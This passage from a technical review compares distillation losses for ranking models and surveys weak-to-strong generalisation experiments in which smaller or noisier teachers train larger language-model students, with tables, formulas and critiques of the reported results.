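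MarginMSE did better than KL on the passages with the lowest scores, so it was not always the more fragile loss. When the passages covered the teacher's whole range of scores, the two losses were nearly equal on MS MARCO, and MarginMSE was slightly better on BEIR for all three students. The choice of passages therefore mattered much more than the choice between these losses. KL also did worse on the top search results than on a wide spread of scores, so InfoNCE's collapse on the top 50 may partly reflect a lack of variety.

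### When the best loss depends on the negatives

*Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2025) varied both the loss and the source of irrelevant passages. The teacher and student rerankers had the same ELECTRA design, but the teacher had trained on more human-labelled data. The contrastive loss, which has the same form as InfoNCE, used human labels. RankNet used only the teacher's ranking, while MarginMSE and KL also used the teacher's scores. The table gives the students' average nDCG@10 on BEIR.

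| Source of irrelevant passages | Contrastive | RankNet | MarginMSE | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.507 | 0.445 | 0.477 | 0.511 |
| BM25 | 0.472 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| Teacher's own ranking | 0.478 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.513 |
| Group of twelve models | 0.502 | 0.488 | 0.523 | 0.463 |

KL was best with random passages, RankNet with passages from BM25 or the teacher, and MarginMSE with passages from the group of models. Studies that each used only one of these sources could therefore disagree about which loss is best. MarginMSE's results varied least across the three non-random sources.

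The BM25 row is the most relevant to weak labels, although BM25 only selected the passages and a much stronger model labelled them. RankNet did slightly better than MarginMSE in that row despite ignoring the sizes of the teacher's gaps, so matching the exact gaps doesn't always help, even with a good teacher. Parry and colleagues give the formula for reverse KL, so their KL result is not directly comparable with Jang and colleagues' result. Parry and colleagues did not test the hinge loss.

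### Distillation or contrastive training

If true labels are available, an engineer can train on them without a teacher. In *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with distillation on the same queries and passages. They first trained the teacher, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with InfoNCE on MS MARCO's labels. They then trained students of various sizes, either with InfoNCE on the same labels or with forward KL on the teacher's scores. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 on BEIR, both multiplied by 100. The 7B model trained with InfoNCE is the teacher.

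| Student size | MS MARCO, InfoNCE | MS MARCO, KL | BEIR, InfoNCE | BEIR, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 42.1 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 1.5B | 43.5 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| 3B | 43.9 | 44.7 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| 7B | 44.8 | 44.7 | 56.5 | 55.8 |

Students smaller than the teacher mostly did better with KL. The student the same size as the teacher gained nothing on MS MARCO and lost 0.7 points on BEIR. Copying an equally capable model's outputs on the same data gives a student little new information. In Yuanbao-Reranker, a student the same size as its teacher did outperform its teacher, but it also learned from true labels and new queries.

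The 3B student outscored its 7B teacher on BEIR, 57.6 to 56.5. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's weakness on Quora, a dataset of duplicate questions, and report that the teacher leads 56.2 to 55.5 without it. But the teacher's average without Quora is 54.6 when calculated from their scores for each dataset, so the student is still ahead. This is a small example of a student outperforming a more capable teacher on unfamiliar subjects.

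Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on RLHN, a collection of 649,000 training examples from several sources. KL's lead on BEIR was 0.5 points for the 0.5B student and 0.2 for the 3B student. With more training data, InfoNCE overtook KL on the datasets that had contributed training examples, while KL stayed ahead on the others. An engineer with plenty of reliable labels for the target subject may therefore not need a teacher.

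### How the comparisons fit together

None of these studies varied only the teacher's strength, and Morand and colleagues list the effect of teacher quality as an open question. Dehghani and colleagues did use BM25 as the teacher, but their hinge and cross-entropy students had different designs. The table lists the newer comparisons and the original MarginMSE study.

| Study | Teacher quality | Losses | Best result | Confounds |
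|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstätter and colleagues | Strong; over 98% of training pairs in the right order | Pointwise squared error, weighted RankNet, MarginMSE | MarginMSE, by at most 0.004 over pointwise | No hinge or KL |
| Ye and colleagues | Strong; much larger than the student | Pointwise squared error, MarginMSE, their sum | The sum | No hinge or KL; small differences |
| Xu and colleagues, *Yuanbao-Reranker* | Strong; also screened the data | Capped hinge, squared error on capped gaps | Capped hinge | One run each; true labels; no uncapped squared error |
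| Morand and colleagues | Human labels, strong rerankers or a language model | InfoNCE, MarginMSE, hinge, cross-entropy, two ranking losses | InfoNCE, then MarginMSE | Labels and passages changed with the loss |
| Jang and colleagues | Strong; much larger than the student | Forward KL, MarginMSE | Nearly equal with varied passages | No hinge; rescaled teacher scores |
| Parry and colleagues | Same design as the student reranker, with more training | Contrastive, RankNet, MarginMSE, KL | Depends on the passages | No hinge; contrastive loss used human labels |
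| Xu and colleagues, *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* | Larger than the student, or the same size | InfoNCE, forward KL | KL with a larger teacher, in most cases | Labels changed with the loss |

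## Weak-to-strong experiments on language models

Nearly all the teachers in the loss comparisons above were at least as capable as their students. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead studied teachers weaker than their students. They had smaller pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family label training data for larger ones. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing as pretraining the smallest.

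### Small GPT models as teachers

The researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on true labels for half of a dataset. They used it to label the other half, then trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, and its performance was the upper reference point for calculating the performance gap recovered.

For one group of tasks, the researchers turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. In chess puzzles, the student had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, using data collected for ChatGPT. This task works like ranking, with replies in place of documents, and its loss is the soft pairwise cross-entropy described earlier.

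| Task | Performance gap recovered | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every combination, but a student can outperform a weak teacher without having improved. The models had seen chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles without further training. Learning from much weaker teachers made some students solve fewer puzzles than before.

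In chess, accuracy kept rising with student size, instead of levelling off, when the models were trained in a chain. A small model taught a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The same procedure helped only a little on the language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues recovered 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people preferred. The gain was this large even when measured against a reference model with the same preparation. The AI agents of Wen and colleagues later reached 97% on a similar task with much smaller models, so the low figures for reward modelling are not an upper limit.

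### Overfitting to the teacher

A flexible student with unlimited weak labels would eventually copy its teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels rose and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the training data. No example had been repeated, so the student couldn't have been memorising individual labels and was instead learning the pattern in the teacher's mistakes.

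Stopping training when accuracy on the true test labels was highest would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language questions. This isn't possible in real use, where the true labels are missing. An engineer can instead stop when the student agrees best with the teacher's labels on questions held out from training, but on the language questions this rule captured only about a third of the possible gain, leaving it about 10 points short of the best stopping point. The results at the best stopping point are also slightly overstated, because that point was chosen as the highest of many noisy measurements.

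Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their teachers. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its teacher at a rate equal to the teacher's accuracy. Agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have shared some of their teachers' mistakes.

Larger students agreed less with the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the opposite trend, but their students had no pretraining and were never larger than the teacher. On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with a teacher's wrong answer must be right, so the figures can't show whether larger students resist copying or just know more of the answers.

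### The confidence loss

If a large student often knows better than its teacher, training can give some weight to the student's own opinion. Burns and colleagues did this with an auxiliary confidence loss. Let $w$ be the teacher's probability that the answer is yes and $s$ the student's. Let $\hat s$ be the student's answer turned into a hard label, which is 1 if $s$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

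$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(w, s) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat s, s),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's own answer. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the formula is equal to ordinary cross-entropy with the label

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,\hat s.$$

The student therefore trains on a mix of the teacher's answer and its own. The weight $\alpha$ on its own answer starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student time to learn from the teacher what the task is before its own answers count for much.

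With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median gap recovered on the language questions rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed less with its teacher, mainly on the questions the teacher got wrong, and it overfitted less. When the teacher and student differed widely in size, stopping training at the best point would now have added only about 5 points, compared with 15 under plain cross-entropy.

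Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss. The loss also helped little or not at all when teacher and student were close in size, or on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

This effect is much larger than any difference between hinge, MarginMSE and KL in the ranking experiments. But the confidence loss is still cross-entropy, only with different labels, and the improvement comes from what the student had already learned. Burns and colleagues also tried generalised cross-entropy, which other researchers had designed to tolerate wrong labels, and it did no better than ordinary cross-entropy.

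### How the confidence loss can entrench a mistake

The formula uses the student's own answer whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.1, the student gives it a probability above 0.5, and the threshold is 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the compromise label is $0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.75 = 0.775$, so training keeps the student's answer at yes. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the label is 0.325, so training lowers the student's probability below the threshold. The student's hard label then switches to no and the compromise label drops to 0.075, so the student ends up more confident in no than the teacher.

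In general, a student that favours yes keeps its answer if

$$\alpha > \frac{0.5 - w}{1 - w}.$$

The right-hand side is never more than 0.5, so once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, the loss on a question can no longer reverse the student's answer to that question, however confident the teacher is. Only what the student learns from other questions can still change it. When the teacher is less confident, the loss stops being able to reverse the answer earlier in training. For the largest students, a teacher probability of 0.4 can no longer reverse a yes after about 4% of training, and a probability of 0.1 can no longer do so after about 12%.

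Reinforcing the student's own answers helps if the student is right in most of its disagreements with the teacher. This is likely when a very large student learns from a very small teacher, but much less certain when the two models are similar in size, which fits the poorer results for such pairs. Burns and colleagues did not count how many of the student's own mistakes this reinforced, so the size of the harm is unknown.

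The threshold can also cause mistakes. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as yes, which suited their balanced datasets. If only 20% of the true answers were yes, at least 30% of the hard labels would be wrong. An engineer can set a different share, but has to estimate it from the teacher's predictions. The method also has no obvious extension to tasks with open-ended answers, which have no short list of classes to balance.

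### Reversing the loss

Yao and colleagues kept the teacher's labels but changed the direction of the loss to reverse KL, whose theory they developed in the proofs above. They tested it on pairs of chat replies, where the student had to pick the more harmless or the more helpful one. In each test, the teacher labelled 4,000 pairs and the student trained on them once.

The experiments used six teacher-student pairs from the GPT-2 family on both tasks, giving 12 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12. Reverse cross-entropy, which is reverse KL plus a term that rewards the student for being certain, matched or outperformed ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Results with another family, Pythia, were similar.

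The same comparison on larger Qwen2.5 models gave smaller differences. The table shows accuracy (%) on the harmlessness task.

| Teacher and student | Cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B teaches 7B | 95.00 | 95.07 | 95.28 | 95.36 |
| 3B teaches 14B | 95.90 | 95.70 | 95.80 | 96.10 |
| 7B teaches 14B | 96.12 | 96.44 | 96.51 | 96.82 |

Cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient, so the differences between their columns, which are as large as 0.32 points, must come from chance or small numerical effects. Reverse KL leads forward KL by at most 0.22 points, which is too small to trust. The evidence for reverse cross-entropy is a little stronger, since it leads the better of the two forward losses by 0.2 to 0.4 points in every row.

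The reverse losses helped more when the researchers damaged the labels by swapping the teacher's probabilities for the two replies in a random share of the training pairs. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium when the smaller GPT-2 Base was its teacher.

| Share of labels swapped | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| 20% | 86.3 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
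| 30% | 81.7 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 72.8 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 45.4 | 59.7 |

This fits the earlier slopes, because a wrong label has little effect under reverse KL once the student gives the right answer a high probability. The gains were smaller with GPT-2 Large as the student. With GPT-2 Base as its teacher, reverse KL was slightly behind forward KL when 10% of the labels were swapped, but about 7 points ahead at 40%. Each figure comes from a single run. The last row, where half the labels are swapped, means little because right and wrong labels are equally common.

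Random swaps are also the easiest mistakes for a student to overcome. The experiment shows that reverse losses can help against random noise, but it does not show that they help against systematic mistakes. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify a weak model's biases.

The two methods can be combined. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with reverse cross-entropy inside the confidence loss further improved the results of GPT-2 students on the harmlessness task.

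### Removing wrong labels also removes hard questions

An engineer can try to discard wrong labels instead of making the student less sensitive to them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics problems in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Their teachers were Llama 3 8B Instruct and DeepSeek 7B Chat, and their students were the untuned 70- and 67-billion-parameter models from the same families.

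The teacher solves each problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. If seven of the ten attempts agree, the confidence is 70%. The student trains only on problems whose confidence meets a chosen threshold. This works because failed attempts often arrive at different answers. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the wrong label gets 100% confidence and passes the filter.

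As the threshold rose, the labels became more accurate, but beyond a certain point the students got worse. Problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Filtering lowered the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. The teacher was unsure mostly about hard problems, so filtering meant to remove wrong labels also removed many of the problems that a strong student had the most to learn from.

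Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The first-stage student, which was better than its teacher, attempted each discarded problem ten times. The researchers kept an answer if most of the ten attempts produced it, added these answers to the first training set, and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined set. The table shows the performance gap recovered (%), with the peak result for the second stage.

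| Students and test | All teacher labels | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.2 | 98.6 | 120.5 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 36.2 | 112.8 | 121.3 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 51.4 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 65.9 | 119.5 | 126.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the filter. This measure exaggerates the second stage's contribution because some of the gaps between the teacher and the student trained on true solutions are narrow. For DeepSeek on MATH, the reported accuracies imply a gap of only about 8 points. The second stage raised accuracy from 21.2% to 21.8%, which is three more problems out of 500.

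Values above 100% mean the student did better than the copy trained on true solutions, so that copy was not a real upper limit. The teachers' developers had already tuned them to follow instructions, so they were weak only compared with their students. Like the confidence loss, the second stage uses the student's own answers as labels, so a mistake that the student repeats in most of its ten attempts goes into the final training set.

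Burns and colleagues had been less successful with filtering. They kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the teacher was most confident about. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. They also trained models on easy chess puzzles with true labels. These models improved on average but were no better on hard puzzles than before training, which again suggests that clean labels on easy questions are not enough.

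### Reading the teacher's hidden states

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, which they call a neural trust function, to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is correct. The network uses the activity in the teacher's last layer at the final word of the answer. This activity may indicate correctness better than the teacher's stated confidence, which can be misleading.

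The trust function needs training questions with known answers, but these can come from another dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained it on one multiple-choice benchmark and used it on five others. They kept the teacher's most trusted labels and trained the student on them with cross-entropy or, for mathematics, with reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy (%). The results in the last three columns come from equal numbers of training examples.

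| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 4.3 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
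| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Trusted labels did better than random ones in every row and came close to true labels in most. The exception is chess with OLMo2, where the student still scored 13 points lower than it did with true labels.

Qwen3 students learned chess better from the trusted labels than from the true ones. One reason is that the trust function selects more of the easier puzzles. To measure this effect, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained other students on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty. The easier mix explained most of the advantage for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. The 14-billion-parameter student did slightly worse with the easier mix than with a random one (35.9% against 38.1%), so its gain from the trusted labels must have another source. Its lower score agrees with Shi and colleagues' warning about losing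 hard questions.

About 95% of the labels were correct. Replacing the other 5% with the official answers lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 44.1% to 43.6%. Some of the supposedly wrong moves were good, and a chess program often rated them above the official answer. But the students still did well when trained on the official answers to the same puzzles, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles.

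Training in several steps also helped more with trusted labels. When each Qwen3 student became the teacher of the next larger one, the largest reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. With random weak labels, the same steps raised accuracy only from 38.1% to 39.1%.

An engineer with a small checked sample can choose how strict to be. If $\hat r$ is the share of wrong labels among the $n$ checked examples above a trust threshold, the true share is at most

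$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. With 5% wrong among 500 checked examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is about 10.5%. This holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens it.

The method needs a related task with true labels, and it works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It can find mistakes that leave a trace in the teacher's hidden states, so it doesn't apply when the teacher is a formula such as BM25, which has no hidden states.

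### The most accurate teacher may not be the best one

If several teachers are available, picking the most accurate one seems sensible. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be wrong. They build on the misfit theorems. In the simplest case, where training is a projection, the student's squared error is

$$A + \text{the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent},$$

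where $A$ is the error the student would have with true labels. Suppose one teacher has a squared error of 5, of which the student can represent 1, and another has an error of 3, all of which the student can represent. The first teacher is less accurate, but its student has an error of $A + 1$ instead of $A + 3$.

The same reasoning applies to combining several teachers' labels. Choosing weights to minimise the error of the combined labels can nearly exclude a teacher whose large mistakes the student would have filtered out, so these weights can be far from the ones that produce the best student.

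No amount of unlabelled data can determine the best weights for the teachers. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, teacher labels and trained students, but the best mix gives a weight of 5/8 to the first teacher in one and to the second teacher in the other. Only true labels can distinguish the two situations, but a modest number may be enough. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most $v(m-1)/n$, where $m$ is the number of teachers, $n$ is the number of true labels and $v$ is an upper bound on their average squared size. With five teachers, 400 labels and $v = 1$, the bound is 0.01, regardless of how many features the student has.

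These results cover squared loss and students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, such as a linear layer on frozen features. The experiments used only synthetic data. In one constructed group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the errors had structure and 0.70 when they did not. It is not known how often accuracy is a poor guide to a teacher's value in practice, although Frohmann and colleagues' ranking teachers were one real case.

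### When the teacher relies on the background

A teacher may also rely on a clue that often accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so an image classifier can learn to recognise the scenery instead of the animal. This link between scenery and animal, called a spurious correlation, misleads the classifier on the minority of pictures with unusual backgrounds. Liu, Dong and Lei (2026) study what a student learns from such a teacher in *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

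Their theory uses linear regression with a squared loss. Let $a$ be the share of minority examples in the teacher's training data, $b$ the share in the student's data and $c$ the share in the test. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, their errors are proportional to

$$\text{teacher: } k + D(c-a)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + D(b-a)^2.$$

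Here $k$ is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses, and $D$ measures how different the two groups are in the teacher's representation.

With $k = 3$, $D = 40$, $a = 0.4$ and a balanced test ($c = 0.5$), the teacher's error is 3.4. A student whose data also has 40% minority examples has an error of 1. If only 10% of the student's data are minority examples, its error is 4.6, which is worse than the teacher's, and more data from the same source doesn't help.

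The formula also implies that if the teacher learned from data with 10% minority examples, a student does better training on a pool with the same share than on a balanced one, even when the test is balanced. A student that cannot represent the teacher's background features learns the teacher's rule as it applies to the average background in the pool. The rule is most accurate when that average matches the one in the teacher's training data, just as a fitted straight line is most reliable near the average of its data.

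In this model, the background is unrelated to the answer. The teacher relies on it because its labelled data are noisy and limited, and more labelled data would reduce that reliance. The theory therefore doesn't describe a teacher like BM25, which would repeat its mistakes however much data it had.

In the paper's 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on four image datasets, using pretrained networks with frozen features. As predicted, more minority examples in the student's pool increased the student's gain over the teacher when the teacher had learned from balanced data, but a more balanced pool reduced that gain when the teacher had learned from unbalanced data.

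### Retraining with generalised cross-entropy

To improve the students, Liu and colleagues added a second round of training. They selected the examples on which the student was most confident and retrained it on the teacher's labels for those examples. For this round they used generalised cross-entropy. If the student gives the labelled answer a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

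where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log p$. At $q = 1$ it is $1-p$, which for two possible answers is the symmetric sigmoid loss. Its slope is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by $p^q$, so a label that the student finds very unlikely has less influence. With $q = 0.7$, a label to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual effect, while one at 0.02 keeps about 6%.

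Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the four datasets. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads models about the kind of bird, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by a relative 21%.

The researchers also removed each part of the method in turn. When the teacher was biased and the pool was balanced, the choice of examples mattered much more than the loss. Retraining on the whole pool instead of the confident part lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while replacing generalised cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point. The loss mattered more when the teacher was balanced and the pool was biased, where the same replacement lowered accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points.

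The selection works partly by leaving out minority examples, which makes the pool resemble the teacher's training data, but it doesn't correct the teacher's labels for that minority. The experiments also used only image models, and it is uncertain whether the same loss would help a language model, because Burns and colleagues found no benefit from it.

### What the student knew beforehand

After weak training, a student may answer a question correctly because it learned the task from the teacher or because it knew the answer from pretraining. The performance gap recovered doesn't separate these cases, because it is measured from the teacher's accuracy. In the trust experiments, the OLMo2 student scored 73.8% on general knowledge before any weak training. The teacher scored 43.1% and a student trained on true labels scored 81.2%, so the untrained student had already recovered 81% of the gap.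 Training on random weak labels raised this to only 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the untrained student's accuracy, which gives 12% for the random labels and 96% for the trusted ones. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest GPT models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full training on many language tasks. The knowledge was already in the models and easy to bring out. Much of it probably came from text in which people discussed similar questions, so the students had in effect been trained on good human answers before they were trained on the weak teacher's labels. A model that has to go beyond what people know would not have had such answers in its training data.

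They tried to rule out such help in an experiment with images. The students' features came from DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels, and the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% and a stronger one reached 64.2%, closing 58% and 41% of their respective gaps. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a student learned without labels, at least in image recognition with frozen features.

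### Whether people make the same kind of mistakes

How well a small model can stand in for a human supervisor depends on how easily a large model can predict each one's mistakes. A small model's mistakes may be hard to predict. Human mistakes may be much easier to predict and copy, because the large model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which copying the teacher takes no skill, by adding the teacher's verdict to every question in a sentence such as "I think this is correct". The average performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary cross-entropy, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

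Simple patterns of mistakes were also harmful without such a hint. In another test, the researchers made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student picked up the pattern much faster than it picked up a real small model's mistakes. The student often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels were random. A tired annotator who skims long texts would make mistakes closer to the long-question pattern than to random ones.

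All the weak labels in these experiments were artificial or came from models. Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which third graders would label a strong model's training data.

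## Pretraining and on-policy distillation from weaker or noisy teachers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, so a teacher can supply a soft label for every position in a text. In pretraining, the text also provides the actual next token, and the student can learn from both through the same mixed loss that Mason-Williams and colleagues used. Ordinary next-token prediction replaces training on true labels, and $\alpha$ is again the teacher's share.

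### Small teachers for larger students

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained 24 teachers with 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8.0 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of educational web text. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six values of $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 and compared the student with the same model trained on the same data without a teacher.

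The table shows the percentage improvement over that baseline. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a model choosing evenly among 12 tokens would have a perplexity of 12. The first three columns of results use the best $\alpha$ for each measure, and the last uses the teacher alone.

| Teacher (parameters, tokens) | Perplexity, training source | Perplexity, 11 other sources | Accuracy, 15 benchmarks | Perplexity, training source, $\alpha = 1$ |
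|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 | −68.7 |
| 0.7B, 30B | −1.2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −31.6 |
| 0.7B, 50B | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −21.8 |
| 0.7B, 300B | 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.5 | −7.0 |
| 1.7B, 50B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | −5.9 |
| 1.7B, 300B | 3.3 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 8.0B, 30B | 3.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 8.0B, 100B | 4.2 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 8.0B, 300B | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The 0.7B teacher trained on 50 billion tokens was clearly a weak teacher, since it was smaller than the student and had seen no more text. It made the student slightly worse on the training source and 1.6% better on other sources. Most of that gain came from two collections of code and one of mathematics. On one code collection, the teacher's perplexity was 47% higher than the baseline student's, yet the student improved by 6.8%.

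The benchmark gains from weak teachers are less convincing. They are relative, so a 1.3% gain on a baseline accuracy of 40.1% is about half a percentage point. Two 3.8B models that Lu and Liu trained on 50 billion tokens without a teacher, with different random seeds, differed by more than that, scoring 42.9% and 42.2%. Choosing the best $\alpha$ by the test results also slightly inflates the gain for every teacher.

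The perplexity results also held for larger students. When 8.0B students learned from teachers of the three smaller sizes, with every model trained on 50 billion tokens, the students predicted text from other sources 1.4% to 4.8% better and text from the training source 0.6% to 3.2% worse.

More training did not always make a teacher more useful. The 8.0B teacher helped the student most on other sources after 100 billion tokens of training, and most on the benchmarks after 30 billion, although the benchmark figures in between fluctuate by about a point. The longer a teacher no larger than the student had trained, the more it lowered the student's perplexity, and at 300 billion tokens the 1.7B teacher was the best of all on other sources and on the benchmarks. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's fit with the student matters more than its size.

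### Why the true next token limits the harm

With the teacher alone, the 0.7B teacher at 50 billion tokens raised the student's perplexity by 21.8%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it raised it by 0.3%. As in the earlier copying experiments, the mixed loss pulls the student towards a blend of the true label and the teacher's probabilities. If $g$ is the true probability of a token and $w$ the teacher's, a student that sees enough text settles at

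$$(1-\alpha)\,g + \alpha\,w,$$

so its error is $\alpha$ times the teacher's. If the truth is 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.4, a student with $\alpha = 0.2$ ends up at 0.56.

This explains why the harm is small, but a weak teacher can only help because text is limited. Suppose the student sees $n$ examples of a similar context. The true tokens are a random sample, and the blended label has an expected squared error of

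$$(1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{g(1-g)}{n} + \alpha^2\,(w-g)^2,$$

provided the teacher's error is unrelated to that sample. With ten examples and the same teacher, the error is 0.024 without the teacher, 0.017 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.040 at $\alpha = 1$. With 100 examples, the teacher at $\alpha = 0.2$ raises the error from 0.0024 to 0.0031. A weak teacher should therefore help most in contexts the student has rarely seen. This fits Lu and Liu's finding that the gains were largest on tokens where the baseline was most uncertain, and it may explain the results on code, which is probably scarce in educational web text.

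Lu and Liu also sorted tokens by whether the teacher and the baseline ranked the true token among their ten most probable. The student's perplexity was 30% to 40% better than the baseline's where only the teacher did, and 55% to 65% worse where only the baseline did. Part of the worse result is a selection effect, because any second model would look worse than the baseline on tokens chosen for the baseline's success. Lu and Liu cite the gains on hard tokens as evidence that distillation does more than soften the labels. However, they compared distillation with a calculated profile of label smoothing and did not train a student with a uniform teacher, the control that had improved image and sound classifiers without any teacher knowledge.

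The runs with $\alpha = 1$ come closest to training on weak labels alone, but they are a harsher test than the experiments by Burns and colleagues. In those experiments, the students were pretrained before they were trained on weak labels, whereas the students here started from random weights and had nothing else to learn from.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student that trains on other people's text may do badly when it has to continue its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then gives a probability to each token in it. If $w$ and $s$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, the training signal for a token $y$ is

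$$\log\frac{w(y)}{s(y)}.$$

If the student gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8 instead, the signal is 0.5 and training makes the token more likely. The average signal over everything the student might write is the negative reverse KL divergence.

The text is now typical of the student but not of the teacher. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) points out that the teacher's probabilities describe how it would continue such text, which may be a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

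### Training only on the noisy signals

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how often this goes wrong. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B with its long-reasoning "thinking mode" switched off. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they took one right and one wrong answer from the student. They called the teacher's signal noisy if it was negative on a right final answer or positive on a wrong one. The noise rate was 30.6% with a 4B teacher, 34.7% with a 30B one and 50.6% with a 235B one. The largest teacher gave a negative signal to about 97% of the final answers, right or wrong, so its signal was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

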